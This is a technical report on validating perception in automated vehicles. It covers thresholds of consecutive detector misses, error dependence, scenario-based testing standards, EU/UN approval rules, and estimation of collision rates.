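4. They stop at the detector, because nobody can work out which images would make a neural network miss a car. Instead, they test how often it produces the hazardous pattern.

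In the braking example, the car behaves as if the road were clear whenever it loses sight of the stopped car, so it accelerates at 1 m/s² unless it is already at its top speed of 15 m/s. The most dangerous moment to lose sight of the stopped car can be found with some algebra. When the moving car has slowed to speed v, it is v²/2 + 5 metres away. If it then accelerates for τ seconds, it needs (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop at full braking. Setting this equal to the distance left gives the shortest interruption that leads to contact:

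τ = (4/3)√(v² + 5) − v

This is smallest when v is about 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) and the car is about 8 metres from the obstacle. It then equals 1.97 seconds, the value that Czarnecki and Kuwajima report. The first table shows that an interruption of this length would be harmless at the start of the approach.

Longer interruptions can cause faster impacts. The table gives the worst possible result for each total time without braking, using the injury classes S0 to S3 from ISO 26262:

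| Total time without braking | Highest impact speed | Worst injury class |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The time without braking can be continuous or split into several periods. In one of the paper's examples, two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, as does a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem that a single interruption can always replace several and end in a faster impact, so engineers need to consider only the total time without braking.

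At ten images per second, the approach spans up to 150 images and 1.97 seconds spans 19 complete ones. The tracker can compensate for some of the detector's misses but never adds any, so a collision caused by misses requires at least 19 of them during the approach. A detector that missed the stopped car in 18 of the 150 images, a recall of 0.88, could not cause this collision, regardless of when the misses occurred.

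Nineteen misses are necessary for a collision but not sufficient. If each miss were isolated from the others during the approach, the tracker would bridge them and the car would brake normally. Czarnecki and Kuwajima deliberately include such harmless sequences in the hazardous pattern, which overstates the risk but makes it much easier to calculate.

The calculation also assumes that the car reacts instantly and measures distance and speed perfectly. If its speed estimate were slightly wrong as well, engineers would have to recalculate the 19 using the largest speed error they consider normal.

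Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared the method with real driving software, WISE-ADS, in a detailed simulator. They added reaction delays to their model and adjusted it to the simulated car, which needed at most 56 images to stop and whose tracker bridged nine consecutive misses. The model predicted that 16 misses would be safe, because braking could absorb seven and the tracker nine. They then made the detector miss a stopped car in 23 to 27 consecutive images at the worst moment, running each case 100 times. There were no collisions with 23 misses, but 17% of runs with 24 misses and every run with 27 ended in one. The model was too cautious mainly because they had assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could whenever it lost sight of the obstacle.

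The proposed requirement limits the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 images. This is less cautious than the model, which guarantees safety only up to 16 misses. The simulations do not guarantee safety for 17 to 23 misses, because 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. A developer who wants to keep the model's guarantee would have to treat 17 or more misses as hazardous.

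### The stopped-car safety case

The stopped-car problem first appeared in an earlier safety case from the same group. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that arguments about whole cars concern crash rates, while arguments about detectors concern things like the share of objects found, and that little connects the two. They connect them by splitting the probability of a crash into three factors:

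P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(error pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

The detector mainly affects the second factor. In the example, the car travels at up to 40 km/h and its laser scanner scans the surroundings ten times a second. The car normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and can brake at 2.86 m/s² at most. With so little braking in reserve, an interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five scans, is enough to cause a collision if it begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a collision requires the detector to miss the stopped car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times during an approach of up to 55 scans.

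Salay and colleagues tested a detector called PointPillars on KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit, allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 scans | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

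Weighting each kind of scene by how common it is gives an upper limit of about one hazardous pattern in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for 89% of this limit, although they are rare and the detector did slightly better in them. Their own upper limit is high only because there were so few scans to test. Collecting more scans of crowded scenes might therefore reduce the calculated risk more than improving the detector would.

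The safety case assumes that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and that every hazardous pattern ends in a crash. At 40 km/h, this means 80 approaches an hour and a limit of one crash per 125 hours. That rate is far too high for a real car, but both assumptions are meant to exaggerate the danger.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which understates the danger. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not hold for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If all the misses in the test came from cars that the detector never recognizes, the hazardous pattern would occur in about one approach in 20 instead of one in 10,000, with the same miss rate.

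### Fourteen misses in a row

A simpler calculation shows how much dependence matters. Suppose that a detector misses a car in 1% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car in 14 given successive images is

0.01¹⁴ = 10⁻²⁸

If each miss makes a miss in the next image 90% likely, the probability is

0.01 × 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.0025

The detector still misses 1% of images, but in runs that last ten images on average. If there is always a car ahead and the detector processes ten images a second, a run of at least 14 misses begins about every six and a half minutes. If misses were independent, such a run would begin about once in 3 × 10¹⁹ years.

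The result depends strongly on how likely a miss is to continue:

| Chance that the next image is also a miss | Probability of 14 misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁸ |
| 50% | 0.0000012 |
| 90% | 0.0025 |
| 99% | 0.0088 |

A failure probability calculated by assuming independent errors is useless if the errors are even weakly dependent. When dependence exceeds 90%, the probability of failure approaches the miss rate, because nearly every miss belongs to a long run.

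Strong dependence between errors is realistic because successive images are so alike. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a vehicle in the KITTI data that a detector lost for three successive steps, probably because the vehicle was far away and its black surface absorbed laser light.

Assuming independence can also make a tracker discard an object too early. In their example, the tracker is 99.9% sure that the vehicle exists, and the detector misses 5% of real vehicles. If the misses are independent, the probability that the vehicle still exists after three of them is

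(0.05³ × 0.999) / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) = 0.11

The tracker would probably classify a real vehicle as gone. If it allows for persistent misses, the probability is 0.875. Motro and Ghosh built a tracker that estimates whether the detector can currently see each object and also allows for persistent false alarms. These changes improved tracking with all three detectors they tried. However, keeping undetected objects for longer may make the car brake for objects that are no longer there.

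The 90% model is too simple, because it makes the next miss equally likely after one miss or after 50. A run that has lasted two seconds probably has a persistent cause, such as a vehicle unlike any in the training data, so it is more likely to continue than one that has just begun. Developers should therefore count long runs in recorded drives instead of extrapolating from short ones.

### A monitor that found no hazardous misses

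A car could also use a monitor, a program that runs alongside the detector and warns when its output may be wrong. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) designed one that learns readable rules from the weather, road type, time of day and image quality. They illustrate it with the same stopped-car example, including the threshold of 14 misses.

The monitor sorted the training images into ten groups of similar conditions and classified the detector as unreliable in two of them. One group contained dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights, and the other contained certain overcast city scenes by day. Salvi and colleagues excluded these conditions from the car's operational design domain and tested the monitor on the remaining 87% of the validation images.

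Salvi and colleagues' monitor detected none of the hazardous misses, which occurred in about 0.5% of images, and gave false warnings in 3.2% of images. A neural network trained for the same task caught about 85% of the hazardous misses but gave false warnings in 77% of images, so the car could hardly have used its detector. When Salvi and colleagues counted all misses, not only hazardous ones, their monitor caught about 4%.

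The paper attributes the lack of any safety gain to the exclusion of the worst conditions, which left little for the monitor to catch. It still concludes that the monitor can make the car safer without making the detector much less available, but its results support only the claim about availability. A monitor that never gave a warning would have caught just as many hazardous misses and caused no false warnings.

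Salvi and colleagues scored images individually, so their experiment did not test runs of misses either. They counted any missed car in the area directly ahead as hazardous. In their safety case, they similarly assumed that every missed stopped car leads to a crash. On that assumption, their 23% upper limit on the miss rate would allow 18 crashes an hour at 40 km/h with a stopped car every 500 metres. The corresponding limit from Salay and colleagues is more than 2,000 times lower. They used a different detector and dataset, but much of the gap arises because they counted runs of 14 misses instead of single ones.

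### The same detector in a different car

The thresholds of 14, 19 and 24 misses describe particular cars as much as they describe detectors. The calculation for the 54 km/h example can be repeated with a planner that brakes later and harder, or with a wet road that limits the maximum braking:

| Planned braking | Maximum braking | Shortest dangerous interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1.97 s |
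| 1 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 1.73 s |
| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1.18 s |
| 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 0.71 s |

Without a tracker, a one-second run of ten misses is harmless in the first three cases but can cause a collision in the fourth. A tracker that bridged nine misses would make that run harmless in the fourth case too. The same detector could therefore pass in a car with that tracker and fail in a car without it.

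In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) replaced the perception part of the driving software Apollo with a simple error model. In one set of simulations, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while the model switched at random between reporting that vehicle and hiding it. The researchers varied the share of time that the vehicle was visible to Apollo and the average length of the gaps in detection, and ran each test at least 30 times. The length of the gaps affected collisions far more than the share of time visible, so detectors with the same recall can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

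Piazzoni and colleagues conclude that perception and decision-making can be judged adequate or inadequate only in combination. They interpret the Tempe crash as a case in which the decision-making could not cope with realistic perception errors.

A supplier can say something about a detector's reliability without knowing which car the detector will go into. The supplier can report how often runs of each length occur under stated conditions, and each manufacturer can apply its own threshold. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest something similar. The detector's specification would limit how often it may produce the hazardous pattern, so the supplier could test the detector separately.

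The manufacturer would have to recalculate the threshold after changing the tracker or the planner, even if the detector stayed the same. Retraining the detector is easier to handle because the safety case by Salay and colleagues keeps its structure, and developers only need to measure the error rates again.

### Systems without a separate perception output

This approach requires a detector whose output people can read. Some newer driving systems consist mainly of neural networks trained together, from the sensor data to the planned path, and may never produce a list of objects. Their parts exchange long series of numbers whose meaning emerged during training, so nobody can say which numbers would amount to a missed car.

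Developers can train another network to translate these numbers into boxes, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima warn that the translation is incomplete. A car missing from the boxes might still influence the planned path, and a car that appears in them might not. The backward analysis therefore cannot trace a collision to a pattern of perception errors in these systems, but it can still be used where neural networks and conventional algorithms exchange readable information.

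The first half of the method works for any design, because it concerns only how the car behaves. In the 54 km/h example, 1.97 seconds without braking can cause a collision, whatever the reason. Testers could measure how often such interruptions occur in an end-to-end system, but they could not say what share were perception failures.

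## Scenario-based testing

The 1.97-second threshold in the braking example applies only when a car travelling at 54 km/h approaches a stopped car on an otherwise empty road. Engineers call such a description a scenario. It specifies the road, the weather, the objects and their movements, so testers can decide in advance what the car should do and which outcomes count as failures. Testers can judge on each run whether a car meets a requirement to stop for a pedestrian who starts crossing 42 metres ahead at dusk, whereas every detector eventually violates a general requirement to "detect pedestrians".

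Scenario-based testing is now central to safety demonstrations in France and other major countries, according to *List of Functional Scenarios* (2025) from DGITM, the French government's transport directorate.

### From a sentence to a single test

Engineers usually develop a scenario in three steps. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a pedestrian crossing a city street at dusk, from the right, in front of an approaching car, with nothing blocking the view. A logical scenario expresses the situation as quantities, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario takes one value from every range, which is enough to set up a test.

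| Quantity | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 30 to 60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Walking speed | 3 to 8 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Time until the car would reach her when she starts to cross | 2 to 5 s | 3 s |
| Light falling on the road | 3 to 400 lux | 10 lux |
| Share of light that her coat reflects | 3 to 60% | 5% |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Dry |

The terms for these descriptions vary. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) calls the verbal description a "scenario class" and uses "scenario" only for the quantitative one.

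In the concrete scenario, the car is 41.7 metres away when the pedestrian starts walking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, assumes that such a car takes 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, then decelerates at 6 m/s². From 50 km/h, it would need about 19.5 metres to stop. It must therefore start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would reach her, which leaves the software 1.6 seconds, or about 16 images at ten per second, to detect her.

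Testers can now set two pass criteria. The car passes if it stops without touching her. The detector passes if it reports her position to within 50 centimetres by the time the car is 25 metres away, and then never loses her for more than three images in a row. Detecting her at 25 metres leaves a reserve of 0.4 seconds for the tracker to confirm the detection.

The two criteria can give different results. If the detector first reports the pedestrian at 20 metres and the tracker accepts her at once, the car has barely enough room to stop, so it passes although its detector fails. On a wet road, the same late detection would cause a collision. The opposite happened in one of SMIRK's simulated tests, where the car hit a running pedestrian although perception had met its requirements. Testers who record only collisions will therefore miss some detector failures and wrongly blame the detector for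 some collisions.

ISO 34505 covers this last step, from a scenario to a test case. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, which gives the standard's scope, a test case needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results, among other things. BSI published the British edition, *BS ISO 34505:2025*, in June 2025.

One logical scenario contains many concrete ones. Five values for each of the five numerical quantities, on both road surfaces, give 6,250 combinations. The light stays between 400 and 3 lux for roughly half an hour after sunset, so a team that ran three ten-minute tests every evening would need almost six years to run them all. Ten numerical quantities instead of five would give about 20 million combinations. Developers therefore run most of these tests in simulation and repeat only some of them on a track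 or a road.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, in the edition from ISO (2022), sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Testing has a different purpose in each:

| Area | Example at dusk | Purpose of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | The pedestrian wears a light coat, and the car has always stopped for her | To check after every update that the car still stops |
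| 2. Known, hazardous | She wears a dark coat, and the detector often finds her too late | To measure how often the car fails and whether a change has helped |
| 3. Unknown, hazardous | The detector overlooks people under open umbrellas, but nobody has tried this | To discover the problem, which moves it to area 2 |
| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | The detector finds people pulling suitcases, but nobody has checked | To confirm this, which moves the scenario to area 1 |

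Discovering a hazardous scenario adds it to area 2, the set of known hazardous scenarios, so a successful test campaign can lengthen the list of known problems. A scenario leaves area 2 only when developers improve the system or restrict its use, for example by barring the car from unlit streets after sunset.

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a separate standard on scenario-based evaluation, defines a hazardous scenario as one in which harm occurs unless something other than the automated driving system prevents it. A "critical" scenario only has to contain a risk factor, a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe. The dusk crossing is critical for every car but hazardous only for those that fail to stop. Retraining can move the crossing from one area to another unnoticed.

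### How engineers find scenarios

Engineers can use expert knowledge to develop test scenarios. In a hazard analysis, they ask what could go wrong at each stage of a drive and write a scenario for every answer. ISO says they can start by examining the traffic situations the car will meet and looking for risk factors, or by examining the system and asking which situations would expose its weaknesses. Both methods depend on someone thinking of the problem, and a team might easily list dark coats and wet roads but overlook umbrellas.

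Recorded driving can supply situations that nobody thought of. Ploeg and colleagues designed a procedure for approving automated vehicles in Singapore that works roughly like this:

1. Cars with sensors record ordinary traffic.
2. Analysts break the recordings into events, such as a driver pressing the brake pedal, and the activities between them. They tag each scenario by weather, road type and manoeuvre, so that someone can later retrieve every recorded crossing in a given kind of weather.
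3. They describe each scenario with parameters, such as speeds and distances, and estimate how often each value occurs.
4. They draw new combinations from these distributions, favouring the extreme values where danger is most likely.
5. They keep the combinations that are critical for the vehicle under assessment and add tests with failed components.

The vehicle is then tested in these scenarios in simulation. If it scores above fixed thresholds, assessors repeat some of the scenarios on a track and on real roads.

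Recordings contain few dangerous moments because most driving is uneventful. Crash data fill part of this gap. They indicate, for example, that the most common conflict between cars and pedestrians is a person crossing the path of a car that is driving straight ahead, which makes the dusk crossing a sensible test. But existing crash data mostly describe human drivers' mistakes. A human driver would be unlikely to make the error that Uber's software made in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's previous positions each time it reclassified her.

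A computer can also search for failures in simulation. Suppose the detector passes the dusk test at 64 lux and fails at 1 lux. The program tries 8 lux, then 2.8 or 22.6 depending on the result, and after six tests it has narrowed the boundary to within about 7%. This takes far fewer tests than trying every light level, but it assumes a single boundary. A neural network might also fail in a narrow band around 40 lux, perhaps because street lights come on at that level and produce unfamiliar shadows, and the search could miss it. Random tests would have some chance of finding the band. An annex of ISO 34502 covers constrained random testing, which varies the conditions at random within set limits, as a way to find unknown critical scenarios.

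### Disturbances of perception in ISO 34502

ISO 34502 has separate annexes for critical scenarios related to traffic, perception and vehicle control. The perception annex is the longest in the standard, at 21 pages. All the annexes are informative, which means they give guidance and contain no requirements.

The standard describes these disturbances in terms of sensor physics. Low light makes a camera's image noisier, black cloth returns little laser light, and a metal barrier can reflect radar waves so that the radar detects an object that is not there. Engineers can derive such effects without knowing whose software will process the data. ISO sees this as an advantage because different manufacturers and regulators can use the same catalogue, adjusting it for details such as where a car's sensors are mounted.

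However, the method leaves out the weaknesses of particular software. The standard gives the example of a machine-learning algorithm that cannot correctly classify an object the sensors have detected, and says that engineers can analyze such problems better by starting from the system. For the dusk crossing, the catalogue would cover the dark coat and the weak light, but not a detector that overlooks people with umbrellas because its training images contained too few of them.

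This division of work is reasonable for conventional software, but less satisfactory for a neural network, because engineers cannot interpret its weights the way they can read code. They can examine the training images for gaps, but otherwise they have to run the detector to find where it fails. A detector could therefore pass every test derived from sensor physics and still have serious weaknesses, so developers also need tests that vary things like posture, clothing and carried objects. ISO 34502 allows for this, since the results of a system-based analysis can become test scenarios too, and engineers can apply the process to a single component such as the detector.

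The standard applies only to limited-access highways, where pedestrians are rare. An engineer testing the dusk crossing in a city can use its method but cannot claim that the standard covers the test.

### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

A list of passed and failed tests does not indicate how often the car will fail in use. To estimate that, engineers can divide the situations the car will meet into classes that do not overlap and use the same kind of weighted sum as in the low-sun example, with encounters instead of hours:

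P(failure) = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

Here fᵢ is the share of encounters that belong to class i, and pᵢ is the probability of failure in an encounter of that class. The table applies this to pedestrian crossings, with hypothetical values:

| Class of crossing | Frequency | Probability of failure | Product | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.0000090 | 7.6% |
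| Dusk, ordinary conditions | 0.099 | 0.0001 | 0.0000099 | 8.3% |
| Dusk, dark coat, wet unlit road | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001000 | 84.1% |
| All crossings | 1 | | 0.0001189 | 100% |

The car fails in about one crossing in 8,400. Crossings on wet, unlit roads at dusk are the rarest class, making up only one in a thousand, but they account for about 84% of the failures. Halving the failures in that class would reduce the total by 42%, while making the detector ten times better in daylight would reduce it by 7%. If the manufacturer kept the car off wet, unlit roads at dusk, the car would fail in only about one crossing in 53,000.

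The calculation also shows why engineers choose their tests deliberately. In 10,000 crossings picked at random, the rarest class would come up about ten times and produce one failure on average, which is too few to learn much from. A thousand tests of that class alone would produce about 100 failures, enough for a good estimate of its 0.1 failure probability.

But the share of passed tests then means little unless each class is weighted by how often it occurs in real use. If testers ran 1,000 tests in each class, they would expect about 100 failures in 3,000 tests, or 3.3%. That is about 280 times the failure probability in real use, because a third of the tests came from a class that makes up a thousandth of real crossings. Results from Ploeg and colleagues' procedure also need weighting, because it deliberately favours extreme values.

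The common classes are hard to measure because even a small failure probability, multiplied by their large share of crossings, can add a lot to the total. A thousand daylight tests without a failure are still compatible with a failure probability of 0.003. Since daylight crossings make up 90% of the total, that would contribute 0.0027, or 23 times the sum in the table. The daylight class therefore needs the most tests before anyone can be confident that the rarest class supplies most of the failures.

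### Uncertain frequencies and missing parameters

The frequencies are estimates too. A recording of 10,000 crossings would include the rarest class about ten times, so its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly twice the recorded one. The failure probability for all crossings would then lie between about 0.00007 and 0.0002, even if testers had measured every pᵢ perfectly.

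This problem is fairly easy to reduce, because the manufacturer can count crossings without observing any failures. With a million recorded crossings, the uncertainty about this frequency would shrink to about 6%. The manufacturer would still need separate counts for each region, since dark coats and wet roads are more common in a northern winter. It would also need a way to identify the crossings in the recordings. If it uses the detector being tested, the count will omit the pedestrians that the detector misses, who are concentrated in the class that matters most.

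Missing parameters are a more serious problem. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand carries an open umbrella that hides her head and shoulders, and the detector misses half of these pedestrians. This adds about 0.0005 to the failure probability, four times the total in the table. If the testers' list of parameters covers light, clothing and speed but not umbrellas, no simulated pedestrian will carry one, and running more tests will not reveal the failure.

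SMIRK's anomaly detector had trouble with a construction worker, which was a real case of this kind. The testers found the trouble only because their test figures happened to include him.

The scenario list can grow, since each miss on the road can supply a new parameter. Ploeg and colleagues would have developers keep uploading driving data after approval to extend the scenario database. This works well for fairly common conditions but slowly for a condition that each car meets once in several years. Someone also has to notice the miss, which is difficult if no collision follows. Random samples of real drives can complement the list.

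### Simulated and real sensor data

A simulator can give the planning software a ready-made list of objects, which tests how the car reacts but bypasses perception. To test the detector, the simulator has to produce the images a camera would record. Dusk is difficult to simulate because the camera amplifies a weak signal and adds noise, headlights reflect from wet asphalt, and a dark coat may differ from the background by only a few shades. An image that looks convincing to a person can still differ from a real one in ways that change the detector's output.

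Developers can check a simulator by running the same concrete scenarios in simulation and on a track, but they have to compare the results scenario by scenario. Suppose a detector fails in 10 of 100 simulated crossings and in 10 of the same 100 crossings on the track, and only two crossings fail in both. The failure rates match, but the simulator predicted only two of the ten track failures, and a developer who used it to search for weaknesses would mostly work on failures that did not occur on the track.

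A simulator that matches reality in tested conditions may not match it in others. For example, one that reproduces dry roads at 100 lux may be misleading for wet roads at 5 lux. Developers most want to simulate cases like this because they are hard to arrange on a track.

Recorded images have real noise and real reflections, so they avoid much of this problem. Developers can replay them through a new version of the detector and count its misses. But a recording shows only what the camera saw on the original drive. If the new version would have made the car brake earlier, the camera would have taken the later images from a different position, so replay cannot show whether the car would have stopped in time.

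Track tests are not entirely realistic either, since they use dummies for scenarios that could end in a collision. The European Commission's rules require these substitutes to match real road users in the characteristics relevant to sensors. A dummy on a moving platform can have a realistic radar signature but not move like a person walking. None of the three methods is adequate alone, but their weaknesses differ, so a failure found in simulation that also occurs on the track and in replayed recordings is unlikely to be an artefact of the simulator.

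### Tuning to the test

Repeatedly testing a detector on the same scenarios used to improve it makes it look more reliable than it is. Suppose a detector fails 20 of a developer's 200 dusk scenarios. The developer studies the failures, adds similar training images, retrains the detector and tests it again, and after several rounds it passes all 200. On 200 new scenarios from the same ranges, it fails 12. The best estimate of its failure rate is now 6%, which is lower than the original 10% but well above the 0% measured on the reused scenarios.

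Finding and correcting failures is a legitimate purpose of testing, but it is a mistake to use the same scenarios both to improve the detector and to measure it. A separate team can keep some scenarios secret for the final measurement, but each set can be used this way only once, because it becomes development material as soon as developers study its failures.

Published catalogues make this harder to prevent, because every manufacturer knows their contents. The European Commission's rules partly address this by having the approval authority choose the combinations of parameters, such as the car's speed and the type and position of the target. A manufacturer can still prepare for the whole published range. That does no harm if the range matches real streets, since working throughout the range makes a detector better, but it leaves pedestrians outside the range unprotected.

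### How much remains unknown

Arguments for scenario testing often include an inference from known scenarios to unknown ones. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020), a presentation on approving automated vehicles, states that with sufficient coverage of known scenarios, one can expect the system to react effectively in the remaining and unknown ones. This is plausible for a car's brakes, which obey the same physics in a new situation, but it needs evidence for a neural network, which may respond very differently to two scenes that look alike to a person.

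Statistics can provide some of that evidence. If scenarios arrive at random, a formula from Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the probability that the next one will be of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of scenarios seen. If 1,000 random crossings at dusk include 30 kinds that occurred only once, about 3% of future dusk crossings will be of a new kind. If the detector failed in a tenth of those, they would add 0.003 to the failure probability at dusk, far more than the 0.0001 the table assumes for ordinary dusk crossings.

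The formula estimates how often unknown scenarios occur, but not how dangerous they are. Its estimate also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the scenarios. An analyst who records only light and clothing will put a woman under an umbrella in an existing category, which keeps the estimate low. Therefore, no amount of scenario testing can prove that area 3 is small.

ISO 21448 does not require such a proof, and ISO 34502 claims only that varying known hazardous scenarios can help to explore unknown ones and reduce their number. This more modest claim seems right. Scenario tests are a good way to find weaknesses and check corrections, but they are a poor basis for claims about everything the car might encounter.

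### What EU and UN rules require

The EU's rules have been in force since 2022 and were last amended in March 2026. They distinguish nominal scenarios, which are ordinary traffic, from critical scenarios and from failure scenarios, which involve failed components. The European Commission defines failure as narrowly as ISO 26262, which requires a fault, so a car that misses a pedestrian in low sun with all its components working has not failed in this sense. The rules cover the miss under "operational safety", whose definition mentions missed and false detections, and they list low sun that dazzles a camera as an example of a critical scenario.

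Under the crossing requirement, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The requirement specifies no light level, so the approval authority largely decides whether a car has to pass the test at dusk. Tests must cover different environmental conditions, and the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the car is also safe in untested conditions.

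Approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where relevant to the car's operational design domain, and manufacturers must show that their simulation results correlate with physical tests. For scenarios that the rules do not list, manufacturers can use expert knowledge or recorded data but must document the method.

The European Transport Safety Council argues in its *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities* that half the population normally walks or cycles faster than the rules assume and is therefore unprotected. It proposes using the speed that 95% of people do not exceed. "Unprotected" is too strong, because for faster pedestrians the car may switch from avoiding a collision to reducing its severity only if it can no longer avoid the collision and the manufacturer can show that the switch makes people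 safer. But a pedestrian's speed does affect how early the car must detect them. A car at 60 km/h has to start braking about 1.6 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. In that time someone walking at 5 km/h covers 2.3 metres and someone hurrying at 8 km/h covers 3.6 metres, so the detector has to find the faster person farther from the car's path, and a test at 5 km/h does not show that it can.

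The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds step-by-step scenarios for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. It also prepares for unlimited production of cars with this feature, while other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The parking feature must avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in the car's direction of travel. In one test, the car must stop for the "smallest relevant object", which testers place at up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp.

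These eight positions vary the object's location but not its appearance or the lighting. The rules define the object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and leave its size to the manufacturer. Under a literal reading, a system that cannot detect toddlers would be tested with a larger object. The approval authority can prevent this because it sets the pass criteria and can demand further scenarios. The general rules also call for special attention to children and prams in parking facilities.

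On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is number 185 in a document from the UNECE (2026), the UN commission that hosts the forum. It is not yet in force. An official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

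The forum adopted a parallel text for countries outside the agreement behind Regulation 185, such as the United States, Canada and China. That text does not directly affect manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country must start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and can decline if it gives a reason.

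The UN rules contain less detail on individual tests than the EU's. When the drafts went to the forum in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass criteria (UNECE, *Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026). Manufacturers still have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (UNECE, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

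One advantage of this approach for learned detectors is that a manufacturer cannot tune its software to a short list of official tests. But it leaves more to the judgement of assessors, who must decide whether the manufacturer's own scenarios are sufficient. UNECE's *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) explains matters such as simulation and confirmatory tests, with examples, but adds no obligations.

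Assessors will particularly need a clear idea of coverage. In the dusk example, five tests can include every listed value of every quantity at least once. Including every pair of values takes at least 25 tests, and including every combination takes 6,250. A manufacturer could describe any of these as full coverage. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (April 2026) proposes judging coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills required, the type of scenario and the traffic rules, and by how these depend on one another. A footnote acknowledges that none of the four is robust evidence of coverage by itself.

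## Estimating failure rates from misperceptions and exposure

Anyone who licenses, insures or sells an automated car needs an estimate of how often it will crash, and scenario tests alone do not provide one. Oboril and colleagues quote a German government position that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving. Checking this requires comparing a system's rate of harm with that of human drivers.

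A company that releases a detector knowing that it misses some pedestrians has accepted some rate of misses, even if it has not estimated that rate. If it writes down an estimate and the assumptions behind it, other people can check them, and engineers can use a target for the whole car to work out how good the detector has to be.

### From perception errors to collisions

Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel and the driving-technology company Mobileye, treat a collision as a coincidence of two things: a perception error that changes the car's safety decision, and a traffic situation in which that error leads to a collision. Suppose a car makes λₚ such errors per hour on average, and each has a probability p of occurring in a dangerous situation. If the car makes X errors in a given hour, the expected number of collisions is pX. Averaging over all hours gives the collision rate and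 the mean time between failures:

λ = λₚ × p  and  MTBF = 1/λ

The full model adds up separate products for each type of error, speed range and kind of driving. Oboril and colleagues applied it to missed vehicles on motorways. They left out false alarms because, in the traffic they studied, a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it lasted more than a second and caused hard braking throughout.

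They took p from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. A situation counted as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car behind was less than five seconds from reaching it:

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
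| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1 | | 0.199 |

The paper's text gives the total as 0.176, apparently by mistake, because that is the value for the middle speed range. The paper's next sentence uses the correct total, 19.9%.

The model can also be used in reverse, to calculate how often perception may fail given a target accident rate. German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres driven. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one accident per 130,000 hours of driving. For an automated car to match this rate, its perception could make at most one severe miss per 26,000 hours.

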